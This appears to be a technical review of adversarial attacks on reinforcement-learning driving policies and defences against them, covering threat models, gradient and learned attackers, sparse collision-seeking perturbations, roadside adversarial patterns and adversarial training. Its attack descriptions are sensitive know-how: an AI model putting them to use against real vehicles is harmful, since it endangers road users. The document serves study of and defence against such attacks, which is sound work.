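# Defending vehicle control learned by reinforcement learning against adversarial perturbation: adversarial training, robust training, input preprocessing and their limits

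## How a driving policy learned by reinforcement learning can be misled through its inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for what happens next, and over thousands of attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Researchers have used it to teach simulated cars to drive on highways, merge from ramps and cross junctions. Training produces a *policy*, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the car's sensor readings into a driving action. A well-documented weakness of neural networks is that someone who knows how a network responds can often compute a very small change to its input that greatly changes its output. In a driving policy the output is acceleration or steering, so a deliberate change like this, called a *perturbation*, can cause a crash.

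### One left turn as a learning problem

In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses oncoming traffic that no signal is holding back. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulates this turn in discrete time steps. At each step, the policy receives an *observation* of 26 numbers. Two are the car's own speed and heading, and the other 24 describe the nearest vehicle in each of six directions within 200 metres, using four numbers per vehicle: relative distance, orientation, speed and direction of travel. The policy responds with an *action*, a single number between −1 and 1 that represents an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². It does not steer, so it only has to learn when and how hard to accelerate or brake.

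After each step the simulator returns a *reward*,

$$r_t = \frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} - c_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is 15 m/s, and $c_t$ is 1 if the car has collided and 0 otherwise. One attempt at the turn is an *episode* and lasts at most 30 steps. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later ones counting slightly less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

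The penalty for a collision therefore equals the reward for one step at full speed, which looks mild. Thirty steps at full speed yield a discounted reward of about 26, so if a crash also ends the episode, most of the deterrent is the future reward the car loses.

The *value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, also give it in recursive form, which in short notation is

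$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. Suppose an oncoming car is close. Accelerating raises the speed term in $r$, but the likely crash sits in the second term and drags $Q$ down. Braking scores worse now and better overall.

Learning algorithms use $Q$ differently. A value-based method such as the deep Q-network (DQN) trains a network to estimate $Q$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. This works when the actions form a short list, for instance brake, hold speed or accelerate. Policy methods train the network that outputs the action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gathers fresh episodes with the current policy and limits how much each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a hybrid that trains a policy network together with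 two $Q$ networks that score its actions, reuses old experience, and adds a bonus for keeping some randomness in the behaviour. Both PPO and SAC can output any acceleration in a range. A perturbation has no effect on a DQN policy's behaviour until it gives a different action the highest estimate, at which point the behaviour changes abruptly. The output of a continuous policy shifts gradually, and an attacker can try to move it towards a chosen value.

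### Camera images and short lists of numbers

Producing the 26 numbers for the left turn takes a good deal of other software. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, divide a self-driving car into perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera images and lidar and radar returns into objects with positions and speeds. A policy that receives a short list of numbers is part of planning and uses perception's output. An end-to-end policy instead maps raw sensor data, typically camera frames, directly to driving commands.

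These two kinds of observation give an attacker different material. An image policy of the classic design receives four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, start from the linear case to explain why that is a problem. If the output were simply $w^\top x$, an attacker who may change each entry of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ could move the output by

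$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

since every entry can contribute its own small push in the harmful direction. With tens of thousands of entries the pushes add up even when each one is invisible. A list of 26 entries offers far fewer terms, and it is probably no accident that attacks on such lists use larger values of $\varepsilon$: 0.03 to 0.07 in the left turn, against 0.001 for many of the image attacks. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because $\varepsilon$ is in whatever units the policy receives. In a list, though, each entry has a physical meaning. If 200 metres corresponded to 1, a change of 0.03 would move a neighbouring car by 6 metres, which is not subtle at a junction.

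Researchers usually choose a simulator to suit the kind of observation the policy receives. SUMO, which hosts the left turn, is a traffic simulator in which the surrounding vehicles follow fixed driver models. Highway-env is a lightweight simulator of multi-lane roads seen from above; *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) uses its highway and merging scenarios. CARLA renders streets in three dimensions, so it can supply camera images, as can AirSim, a Microsoft simulator for drones and cars. Much of the earlier work used TORCS, a racing simulator that provides speed, distance from the centre of the track and lidar-like range readings. In most of these experiments, the researchers add the perturbation directly to the numbers or pixels before they reach the policy. This is a fair way to study the policy's weakness, but it doesn't show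 how anyone would produce the same change in a moving car.

### Why a sequence of decisions is different

Most of what researchers know about such perturbations comes from image classification, where an error on one picture does not affect the next. A driving policy's action changes where the car will be at the next step, and so changes the next observation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the attacker's goal as preventing the car from arriving safely at the end of the task. Many individual errors do not contribute to that goal, so causing a wrong action is not enough for the attacker to succeed.

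One bad steering command on an empty straight road is harmless if the next observation is clean and the policy corrects itself. But small errors in the same direction accumulate. If perturbations shift the car's acceleration by 1 m/s² for three seconds, its speed is off by 3 m/s and its position by 4.5 metres, roughly the length of a car, although no single command looked alarming. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded something like this in their own version of the left turn. In one test episode, all but one of the policies they plotted crashed between about step 15 and step 20, while crossing the junction, after several steps of attack. The individual shifts in action often had no immediate effect, but together they put the car in a situation from which it could no longer turn safely.

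The timing of perturbations matters as much as their accumulation. Sun and colleagues attacked a TORCS policy that steered from sensor readings. Their attacker used a learned model of the simulator to predict, for each of 200 possible steering angles, how far the car would be from the centre of the track three steps later. It intervened only when the predicted deviation was large, and perturbing one step was enough to make the car collide. An older method, which attacked whenever the policy strongly preferred one action over the others, needed to perturb about 80 of 400 steps for the same effect on a comparable policy. It tended to attack on straights, where the preference was strong but a mistake had little effect. The new attacker concentrated on the approach to corners, where the car was already unstable.

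The dependence between steps also saves the attacker computation, because successive observations resemble each other. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) compute one perturbation from a few early frames and add it to all the later ones. This comes much closer to running in real time than solving a new optimisation problem at every step.

### From Atari games to driving

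The first demonstrations, in 2017, did not involve cars. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing that DQN policies were vulnerable to such attacks, and Huang and colleagues with later supporting evidence. Huang and colleagues trained policies on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and two policy methods, then perturbed the screen images given to the trained policies. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. All three training methods produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on one policy frequently worked on another trained separately for the same game, so keeping a policy's weights secret did not fully protect it.

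A change of 0.001 is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. Such an image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so converting it back to that format erases the change. The attacker in this experiment therefore has to change the numbers after the software has converted them from the camera's format. The experiment shows how sensitive the networks were, but not that someone could mislead them by altering what the camera sees.

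*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with perturbations computed from the network's gradients, using a policy that plays Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the policy, and noise of up to 0.05 degraded it badly, whereas gradient-based perturbations succeeded at a size of only 0.001. A policy can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. The effect also depended on timing. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times an episode, did little, but perturbing about 120 frames was very effective when they were chosen because the policy's own value estimate indicated that it was close to scoring. The number of attacked frames is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows which frames were attacked.

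Attacks on driving policies followed within two years. Xiao and colleagues included the driving simulator TORCS among five test environments in 2019, and in 2020 Sun and colleagues caused collisions by attacking a single time step. Huang and colleagues had suggested that strategically placed paint on a road might confuse a lane-following policy. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) tested that idea in the CARLA simulator by searching for the shape and position of a painted pattern, such as a black line, that would make a camera-driven model crash. The attack needs no access to the car's software. The paper covers end-to-end driving models in general, not only policies trained by reinforcement learning.

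Later attacks needed fewer perturbations. *Less is More* (2024) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to choose when to act, and reports collision rates above 90 per cent within three attacks in most cases. On the left turn discussed earlier, the PPO policy of Wei and colleagues completed every turn without interference, but 17.8 per cent of them when an attacker could alter each input entry by up to 0.03 in at most 5 steps of an episode.

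### Where a defence can act

In symbols, the attack replaces the action $a = \pi(o)$ with

$$a' = \pi(o + \delta), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every entry } i,$$

where $o$ is the true observation and $\delta$ the perturbation. Defences fall into three families according to the part of this expression that they change. Surveys divide the field more finely (Demontis and colleagues also list detection, distillation and ensembles of several models, among others), but the coarse division is enough to tell where a given method does its work.

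In *adversarial training*, an opponent perturbs the observations, the actions or the surroundings during training, and the policy has to earn its reward despite this. Kos and Song tried a simple version in 2017 by continuing to train their Pong policy while adding noise or computed perturbations to every frame. The policy became resistant to the perturbations, including some larger than those it had trained on. However, a map of the actions it chose for slightly different versions of a single frame was at least as fragmented as before. Kos and Song called the results preliminary and warned that other, slower attacks might still succeed.

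*Robust training* targets the sensitivity shown in the fragmented map by adding a penalty or a bound that limits how far $\pi(o+\delta)$ may lie from $\pi(o)$. In Fan and colleagues' left-turn example, a policy that would brake at 5 m/s² on the true observation may brake at 6 m/s² on a false one, but should not accelerate. Some methods in this family also prove a limit on the change in the policy's output for every perturbation within the budget. The families can be combined, and both left-turn studies train against an opponent while also penalising inconsistent actions.

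*Input preprocessing* inserts a step $g$ in front of the policy, so that the car acts on $\pi(g(o+\delta))$. The step may smooth the observation, rebuild it from earlier ones, or reject it. In the left turn, a filter could detect that an oncoming car that was 40 metres away and approaching appears to have jumped back to 60. Unlike adversarial or robust training, this defence can be added to a finished policy without retraining it. But the filter also processes every unperturbed observation, and any errors it makes on those directly affect the car's driving.

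## Stating the attack to be withstood: what is altered, by how much, when and to what end

A defence can at best make a policy robust against an attacker with particular powers. A *threat model* describes what the attacker can change, what they know about the policy, how large a change they can make, how many steps they can interfere with, and what outcome they want. Two left-turn policies can both be called "robust" even though the attackers they faced had almost nothing in common.

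### What the attacker changes and knows

Xiao and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the decision process that the attacker alters. An attacker could alter the observation by planting malicious software in the program that processes camera images, or by tampering with a wireless link that carries them. They could alter the action by infecting the actuator (the hardware that turns a command into movement) or interfering with the control signal sent to it. They could alter the dynamics, meaning how the vehicle responds to a given command, by changing the road surface so that the tyres behave differently than in training. In driving, other road users belong on this list too, since a hostile driver can cut in or brake without touching any software.

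Falsifying the observation is a restricted way of changing the action. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that showing the policy a false observation $\tilde{s}$ when the truth is $s$ has the same effect as replacing its behaviour $\pi(\cdot|s)$ with $\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})$. The attacker can therefore obtain only actions that the policy itself would choose for some observation within the budget.

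How much this restriction protects the car depends on the policy. In *Less is More*, an attacker who overwrote the acceleration command caused a collision in 94 to 100 per cent of left turns, and one who could only falsify observations did so in 88 to 98 per cent. *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, a short 2024 study by He and Mori, found a much larger gap in the racing simulator TORCS. Their policy picks one of five steering values. They added errors of 0.1 or 0.3 to the readings of the car's angle and sideways position whenever the car was already turning towards the side of the lane it was on, and this almost never worked. Replacing the chosen steering value with its neighbour in the same situations succeeded in about 60 or 78 per cent of runs, depending on how readily the attack triggered. He and Mori attribute the difference to the coarse steering, because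 a small error in a reading seldom changes which of the five values the policy picks. That is plausible, but they fixed the errors in advance, and errors computed from the policy might have worked more often.

An attacker who has the policy's weights and gradients can make a *white-box* attack. Without them, the attack is *black-box*, and the options depend on whether the attacker can query the policy. An attacker who can't query it has to train a substitute and hope that perturbations that work on the substitute also work on the real policy. An attacker who can submit observations and see the outputs can train an imitation of the policy, or estimate its gradient by nudging each entry of the observation up and down in turn. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per entry, so an image policy with 28,224 pixel values requires 56,448 queries at every step, which is far too slow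 for a moving car. The 26 numbers of the left turn require only 52.

The label on an attack is not always reliable. *Less is More* describes its attacker as black-box, with access only to observations and actions, but generates its perturbations with gradient methods that normally require the weights. It is safer to treat its results as white-box.

### The budget in metres

*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) uses budgets (ε) between 0.05 and 0.1 per observation entry in a left turn and an on-ramp merge. A claim of robustness at ε = 0.05 means little without the scaling applied to the observation before the policy receives it. If the software divides distances by the observation's 200-metre range, this ε lets the attacker misplace every neighbouring vehicle by up to 10 metres. The limit is 5 metres if the software maps the range from 0 to 200 metres onto −1 to 1, and 2 metres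 if it divides by a standard deviation of 40 metres.

A fixed ε also allows the same error in metres for near and far vehicles. Ten metres is about 6 per cent of a 180-metre gap but half of a 20-metre gap, so the attacker can cause the largest relative error at short range, where errors do most harm.

A 10-metre error is larger than ordinary sensor noise, since automotive radar and lidar normally measure distance to well within a metre. A delay of two-thirds of a second could cause it, because an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 10 metres in that time. Bad satellite positioning could also cause it, as could a tracking program that confuses two vehicles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and hits a wall.

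But such a fault shifts one or a few entries, in a direction unrelated to the policy's weaknesses. The attacks described below shift all the entries at once, each in the direction that is worst for this policy at that moment. This requires an intruder who can rewrite the observation inside the car's software, and such an intruder has no obvious reason to stop at 10 metres. The budget makes sense if something else in the car, such as a plausibility check, would notice a larger jump. It also makes sense as a deliberately pessimistic model of measurement error, which is a reading Zhang and colleagues offer. Someone defending a real vehicle should decide which of these they mean, because the two readings lead to different values of ε.

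### Lower reward or a collision

Many attacks aim to reduce the policy's return. In the left turn, low return is a poor measure of danger. With the reward given earlier, a car that drives at full speed and crashes at step 15 has already collected about half of the maximum return, while a car that never sets off earns nothing. An attacker who minimises return would therefore rather keep the car stopped at the junction than make it crash.

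*Less is More* avoids this by giving its attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. Fan, Lei and Chang go slightly further and count a collision only if the attacker intervened, so that the attacker is not rewarded for the policy's own mistakes.

Anyone comparing defences by average reward alone could easily miss a large difference in collision rates. Against the PPO policy in *Less is More*, the collision-seeking attack left an average episode reward of 15.7 and a collision rate of 96 per cent. An attack that pushed the car towards a randomly chosen acceleration at every step left a similar reward, 16.9, but a collision rate of 46 per cent. The random pushes mostly slowed the car down, from an average of 13.1 m/s to 9.8 m/s, while the collision-seeking attack made it slightly faster.

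### A decision process with false observations

Zhang and colleagues give the problem a formal definition, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has the states, actions, rewards $R$ and discounting already described for the left turn, together with probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving from one state to the next. The state-adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of false observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. With a budget of ε per entry,

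$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every entry } i\}.$$

The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one member of this set. The policy then chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, while the reward and the next state still depend on the true $s$. In the left turn, the policy accelerates because it observes a car 60 metres away, but whether the vehicle crashes depends on that car's true distance of 50 metres.

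This problem differs from driving with noisy sensors, where the errors follow fixed probabilities, and from driving on a changed road, where the policy observes the true state but the car responds differently. The analysis also assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. An attacker limited to three attacks meets this assumption only if the state includes the number of attacks remaining.

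For a fixed policy the theory is well behaved. The return under the strongest attacker, $\tilde{V}$, satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big].$$

For each false observation the attacker might show, the formula calculates which actions the policy would take, where they would actually lead, and how much reward the car could still collect from there under further attack. The attacker shows whichever false observation gives the lowest total. Applying the formula repeatedly converges to the same answer from any starting guess. Every fixed policy therefore has a definite worst-case return for a given budget, and finding the attacker that achieves it is a planning problem.

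An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every state and need not involve randomness. Zhang and colleagues show that the defender is guaranteed neither property when an attacker alters what the policy observes. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The attacker shows it the second state when the true state is the first, and the first when the true state is either of the others. The policy then chooses wrongly in every state and earns no reward, whereas a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some.

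A decision at a junction shows why there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose that turning is safe when the oncoming car is 45 metres away but causes a crash when it is 35 metres away, and that the attacker can shift the reading by 5 metres. The attacker can then make the reading 40 in both cases. A policy that waits at a reading of 40 does as well as possible when the true distance is 35 but waits needlessly when it is 45, while a policy that turns does as well as possible at 45 but crashes at 35. Choosing at random gives an intermediate result in both cases. The designer must therefore judge how often each situation arises and how much worse a crash is than a wait, and training cannot remove the need for that judgement. The theorem concerns policies that react only to the current observation, so a policy that remembers earlier readings might avoid this problem.

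There is also an upper limit on what the attacker can cost a policy:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

Here $V$ is the return without an attack, and $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions assign to any set of actions. So if false observations barely change what the policy does, they barely reduce its return. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, as in the left turn, the constant α is about 19,800, while a perfect turn earns about 26. The bound is therefore informative only if no false observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.0013. This makes it a very weak guarantee for any actual car, though it is still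 a good reason to train for stable behaviour.

### One braking decision under attack

Consider a policy that chooses between braking and keeping its speed on the basis of two numbers, the gap $d$ to the car ahead and that car's relative speed $v$, which is negative when the gap is closing. Suppose that braking beats keeping speed by

$$M = 0.7 - 4d - 3v.$$

At $d = 0.30$ and $v = -0.20$, $M$ is 0.1 and the car brakes. If the software divides distance by 200 metres and speed by 15 m/s, these values correspond to a gap of 60 metres closing at 3 m/s. The attacker wants $M$ below zero.

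*Random noise* is the weakest attack. If both entries vary independently and uniformly within a budget of ε = 0.02, only about one draw in 24 flips the decision, because both errors must be fairly large and point the same way. Noise becomes even less effective as entries are added, since random errors mostly cancel. If all entries matter equally in a linear policy, the typical effect of random noise is about 1/9 of the worst case for 26 entries and about 1/290 for 28,224 pixels. This explains much of what Kos and Song found with noise in Pong.

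The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) needs one calculation. The gradient of $M$ gives the rate at which it changes with each entry, here −4 for $d$ and −3 for $v$, and the attacker moves every entry by the full ε against the sign of its gradient:

$$\hat{o} = o - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o M) = (0.30 + \varepsilon,\; -0.20 + \varepsilon), \qquad M(\hat{o}) = 0.1 - 7\varepsilon.$$

The choice flips once ε exceeds about 0.014, which corresponds to making the car ahead appear 2.9 metres farther away and closing 0.2 m/s more slowly than it is.

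For a linear formula, no perturbation within the budget is more effective than the one FGSM finds. A neural network is nonlinear, so one large step can overshoot. Suppose that the formula has an extra term, $10\max(0, d - 0.31)$, so that beyond $d = 0.31$ a longer gap makes braking more attractive again. With ε = 0.025, FGSM moves $d$ to 0.325, where $M$ is 0.075 and the car still brakes. An attacker who takes ten steps of 0.0025 and recomputes the gradient each time turns back when the slope reverses and ends at $d = 0.31$, where $M$ is −0.015 and the car keeps its speed.

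The *basic iterative method* (BIM) and *projected gradient descent* (PGD) both take repeated small steps and pull any entry that leaves the budget back to its edge. BIM starts from the true observation, while PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Fan, Lei and Chang run BIM for 50 steps of ε/50, so an entry that reverses direction even once can no longer reach the edge of its budget. Larger steps might have found stronger perturbations. Against the undefended policies in *Less is More*, FGSM and PGD produced similar collision rates, with neither consistently higher.

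Gradient methods also need an objective to optimise. The braking attack reduces the preferred action's lead over the alternatives. For a continuous policy, the *maximal action difference* attack of Zhang and colleagues pushes the output as far as possible from the output for the true observation. It must start from a small random perturbation, because at the true observation both the difference and its gradient are zero. However, the largest change in action is not necessarily the most harmful, since braking much too hard on an empty road is a large change but harmless.

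Attacks on the value function address this. They look for the false observation $\hat{s}$ that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest true value,

$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\hat{s})\big).$$

The value is computed at the true state $s$, where the car actually is, and only the policy receives the false state. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier version, which used the false state for both, was less successful. Because the attack also depends on how accurate the estimate of $Q$ is, they train a new estimate for the finished policy from its observed behaviour, and penalise estimates that change sharply for small changes in the action. They call this the *robust Sarsa* attack.

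The benefit was large for some of the simulated robots. A humanoid trained with PPO scored about 5,270 without an attack and 5,490 under an attack that used the value network from training, so the policy appeared immune. Under the robust Sarsa attack, it scored 1,040.

### Attackers that plan ahead

All of these methods choose each perturbation for its effect on the current decision, or for its estimated later effect if no further perturbations follow. A stronger attacker plans its perturbations as a sequence. In a left turn, it might slow the car slightly while the junction is still empty. This is harmless in itself, but it puts the car in the oncoming lane when the next vehicle arrives, where a second perturbation can cause a collision.

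Since a fixed policy is just part of the attacker's surroundings, the attacker can learn such plans by reinforcement learning. The direct approach, known as SA-RL, trains a network to output the whole perturbation. This becomes very hard when the observation is an image, because the attacker has to choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues split the work in their method PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). At each step a *director* sees the true state and names an action that it wants the policy to take. An *actor*, which is a gradient search and learns nothing, then looks for the observation within the budget that brings the policy closest to it:

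$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\hat{s}) - \hat{a} \rVert,$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the director's choice. The policy acts, the director receives the negative of the policy's reward, and it learns which requests pay off over time. For policies that act at random, the director names a direction in which to shift the action probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director yields the strongest attacker for the budget. The proof relies on an actor that solves its search exactly, and in practice it solves it approximately.

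Their comparison on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator is the clearest ranking of attacks at equal budgets, although it involves no driving. The figures are average episode rewards for undefended PPO policies, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
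| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The order is the same in every row except for the last two columns of HalfCheetah. The gap between the two learned attackers is much wider with images. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a DQN policy attacked with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel scored 20 against SA-RL and −21 against PA-AD. Random noise within the same budget had no effect.

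More recently, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) refines the choice of entries to alter by training an attacker to put more of the perturbation on the most influential ones, such as those for particular joints of a legged robot. It reports larger losses than with earlier methods. For a driving policy, the corresponding entries would probably be the distance and speed of the nearest conflicting vehicle.

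### Three attacked steps in a left turn

The sparse attacks on driving policies resemble PA-AD, with a limit on timing. If $x_t$ is 1 at an attacked step and 0 otherwise, the attacker must respect

$$\sum_t x_t \le \Gamma,$$

where Γ is much smaller than the length of the episode. In *Less is More* the attacker observes everything the policy observes, together with the number of attacks it has left and the acceleration the policy is about to choose. It outputs two numbers. One switches the attack on or off, and the other is the acceleration it would like to see, which FGSM or PGD then tries to bring about.

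Fan and colleagues found in *Sharpening the Spear* that such attackers are difficult to train, because an attacker that can make only a few moves and is rewarded only for crashes rarely succeeds by chance. They first train a network to imitate 250,000 samples from earlier successful attacks. They then train the new attacker by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for departing from the imitating network and reducing the penalty as the attacker's results improve. The table gives the results for both methods, of which the first uses PGD and the second uses BIM with ε = 0.05 and at most four attacked steps.

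| Attack and task | Policy | Collisions without attack | Attacked steps (average) | Collisions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More*, left turn | PPO | 10% | 2.7 | 96% |
| | SAC | 0% | 3.4 | 98% |
| | TD3 | 20% | 2.1 | 90% |
| | FNI-RL | 2% | 3.0 | 89% |
| *Sharpening the Spear*, left turn | PPO | 2% | 3.1 | 64% |
| | SAC | 1% | 2.7 | 81% |
| | TD3 | 1% | 2.9 | 81% |
| *Sharpening the Spear*, on-ramp merge | PPO | 0% | 2.7 | 83% |
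| | SAC | 1% | 3.0 | 70% |
| | TD3 | 0% | 3.1 | 56% |

TD3 is another method for continuous actions, and FNI-RL is a driving method designed for safety. FNI-RL's extra caution did not help much here, which is unsurprising because when a cautious policy acts cautiously still depends on its readings.

In *Less is More*, attacking at every step took 17 to 23 perturbations per episode and caused collisions in 79 to 100 per cent of episodes, a rate hardly higher than the sparse attack's. Traffic density made a clearer difference than attack frequency. Against FNI-RL, the sparse attack succeeded in about 65 per cent of episodes in light traffic and 88 to 96 per cent in heavy traffic, because there were more vehicles to hit.

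These figures warrant some caution because the policies trained for only 12,000 to 14,000 steps, and the TD3 policy in *Less is More* crashed in a fifth of its turns even without an attack. The two sets of left-turn results also used different limits on the number of attacks, so the lower rates in the second set do not show that its policies were safer.

The training of the attacker is a further source of error, and it can flatter a policy. Without the imitator's help, the sparse attack on the TD3 left-turn policy caused collisions in 39 per cent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five training runs. With help it reached 81 per cent, and the runs hardly differed. A tester who had trained one unlucky attacker would have concluded that the policy was fairly robust. (In the merge the unaided attacker did better against TD3, at 66 per cent against 56, so neither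 version is reliably the stronger.)

Raising the budget ε is a simple way to check an attacker's strength. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack cannot become weaker as ε grows. When Fan and colleagues doubled ε from 0.05 to 0.1 in the merge, however, the collision rate of the imitator alone fell from 16 to 8 per cent. The policy had not become safer, so the attacker must have missed stronger perturbations that the larger budget allowed.

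### A pattern beside the road

An attacker without access to the car's software has to put the perturbation into the scene. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, did this in CarRacing, a simple top-down racing game. They placed a 25 × 30 pixel grey rectangle on the ground beside the track and searched for a pattern that would lead the car to a place they chose, such as off the road to the right.

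The pattern has to work over many frames as it moves and turns in the car's view. The attackers therefore trained a network to predict the next frame from the current frame and action, and used the car's known motion to calculate where the rectangle would appear. They then simulated 25 steps, compared each predicted frame with a picture of the desired outcome, and calculated how each pixel of the pattern affected the mismatch, which required the policy's weights. They adjusted the pattern a thousand times in this way to produce the final design.

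The car left its normal path in all three situations that Buddareddygari and colleagues tried, and its reward over the 25 steps fell by 18 per cent on a straight and by 32 per cent in left and right turns. Random patterns did not reduce the reward in two of the situations and reduced it by 11 per cent in the third. The researchers give no collision rate, and there was no other traffic. On the straight, the car ended up partly off the road, whereas the target picture showed it completely off.

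The budget means something different here than in the left turn. The attackers allowed changes of up to 0.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so anyone could see the pattern, and its size and position were the real constraint. With changes limited to 0.1, the pattern altered the car's actions no more than a random one did. Moving the rectangle away from the track, partly out of view, also weakened the attack, as did extending it to 30 steps, by which time the car had passed the rectangle. The policy received a clean bird's-eye picture of the track, so the result doesn't show whether a billboard seen at an angle through a car's camera could steer the car in the same way.

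## Adversarial training against false sensor readings

A policy that has only ever trained on correct readings gets no practice with false ones, and adversarial training supplies it. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, states the aim as a max-min problem. In the notation of the state-adversarial decision process, it reads

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)),\quad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t),$$

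where θ stands for the policy's weights and ν for the adversary. The inner minimum is the return that remains under the most harmful adversary within the budget. The outer maximum picks the weights for which this worst case is least bad. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a neural network, so training improves the two sides a little at a time.

### The training loop

1. The car drives in the simulator. At each step the adversary takes the true observation, adds a perturbation within the budget and passes the result to the policy. The simulator applies the policy's acceleration to the car's true position and returns the reward.
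2. PPO, SAC or another ordinary algorithm updates the policy from these episodes, just as it would without an adversary.
3. The adversary catches up with the changed policy. If it computes perturbations from the policy's gradients, it simply recomputes them from the new weights. If it is a network of its own, the training program freezes the policy, collects more episodes and updates the adversary on the adversary's reward.
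4. The loop starts again, usually for thousands of rounds.

Suppose that an oncoming car in the left turn is 50 metres away and the adversary reports 60. The policy accelerates and the car crashes. Training on this crash teaches the policy that accelerating at a reading of 60 metres can end in a crash, and after enough such examples it leaves a wider margin by waiting for a larger gap. It still cannot recognise the false reading, since a single reading of 60 looks the same whether it is true or not.

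The loop solves the max-min problem only as well as step 3 finds the minimum. If the adversary fails to find the most damaging perturbations, the policy is never trained on them, and its return during training overestimates its worst-case return.

### Why the recipe from image classification worked poorly

Adversarial training is simple for image classifiers because perturbing a training picture does not change its correct label. A perturbed picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so the network can train on it with the original label. Early work on reinforcement learning copied this method, either by mixing perturbed frames into the policy's stored experience or by perturbing some of the training steps.

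Zhang and colleagues tested the copied recipe in 2020 and found that it rarely helped and often made policies much worse. They trained PPO policies for simulated robots while perturbing half or all of the steps. Without an attack, an ordinary policy for Walker, a two-legged robot, scored about 4,620, while the two adversarially trained policies scored −11 and −113, so they had not learned to walk. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score fell from about 3,170 to 174 and 6. DQN policies for Atari games kept more of their skill but gained no robustness. After training with half of its frames perturbed, the Pong policy scored 10 instead of a perfect 21 without an attack, and it still lost every point under attack.

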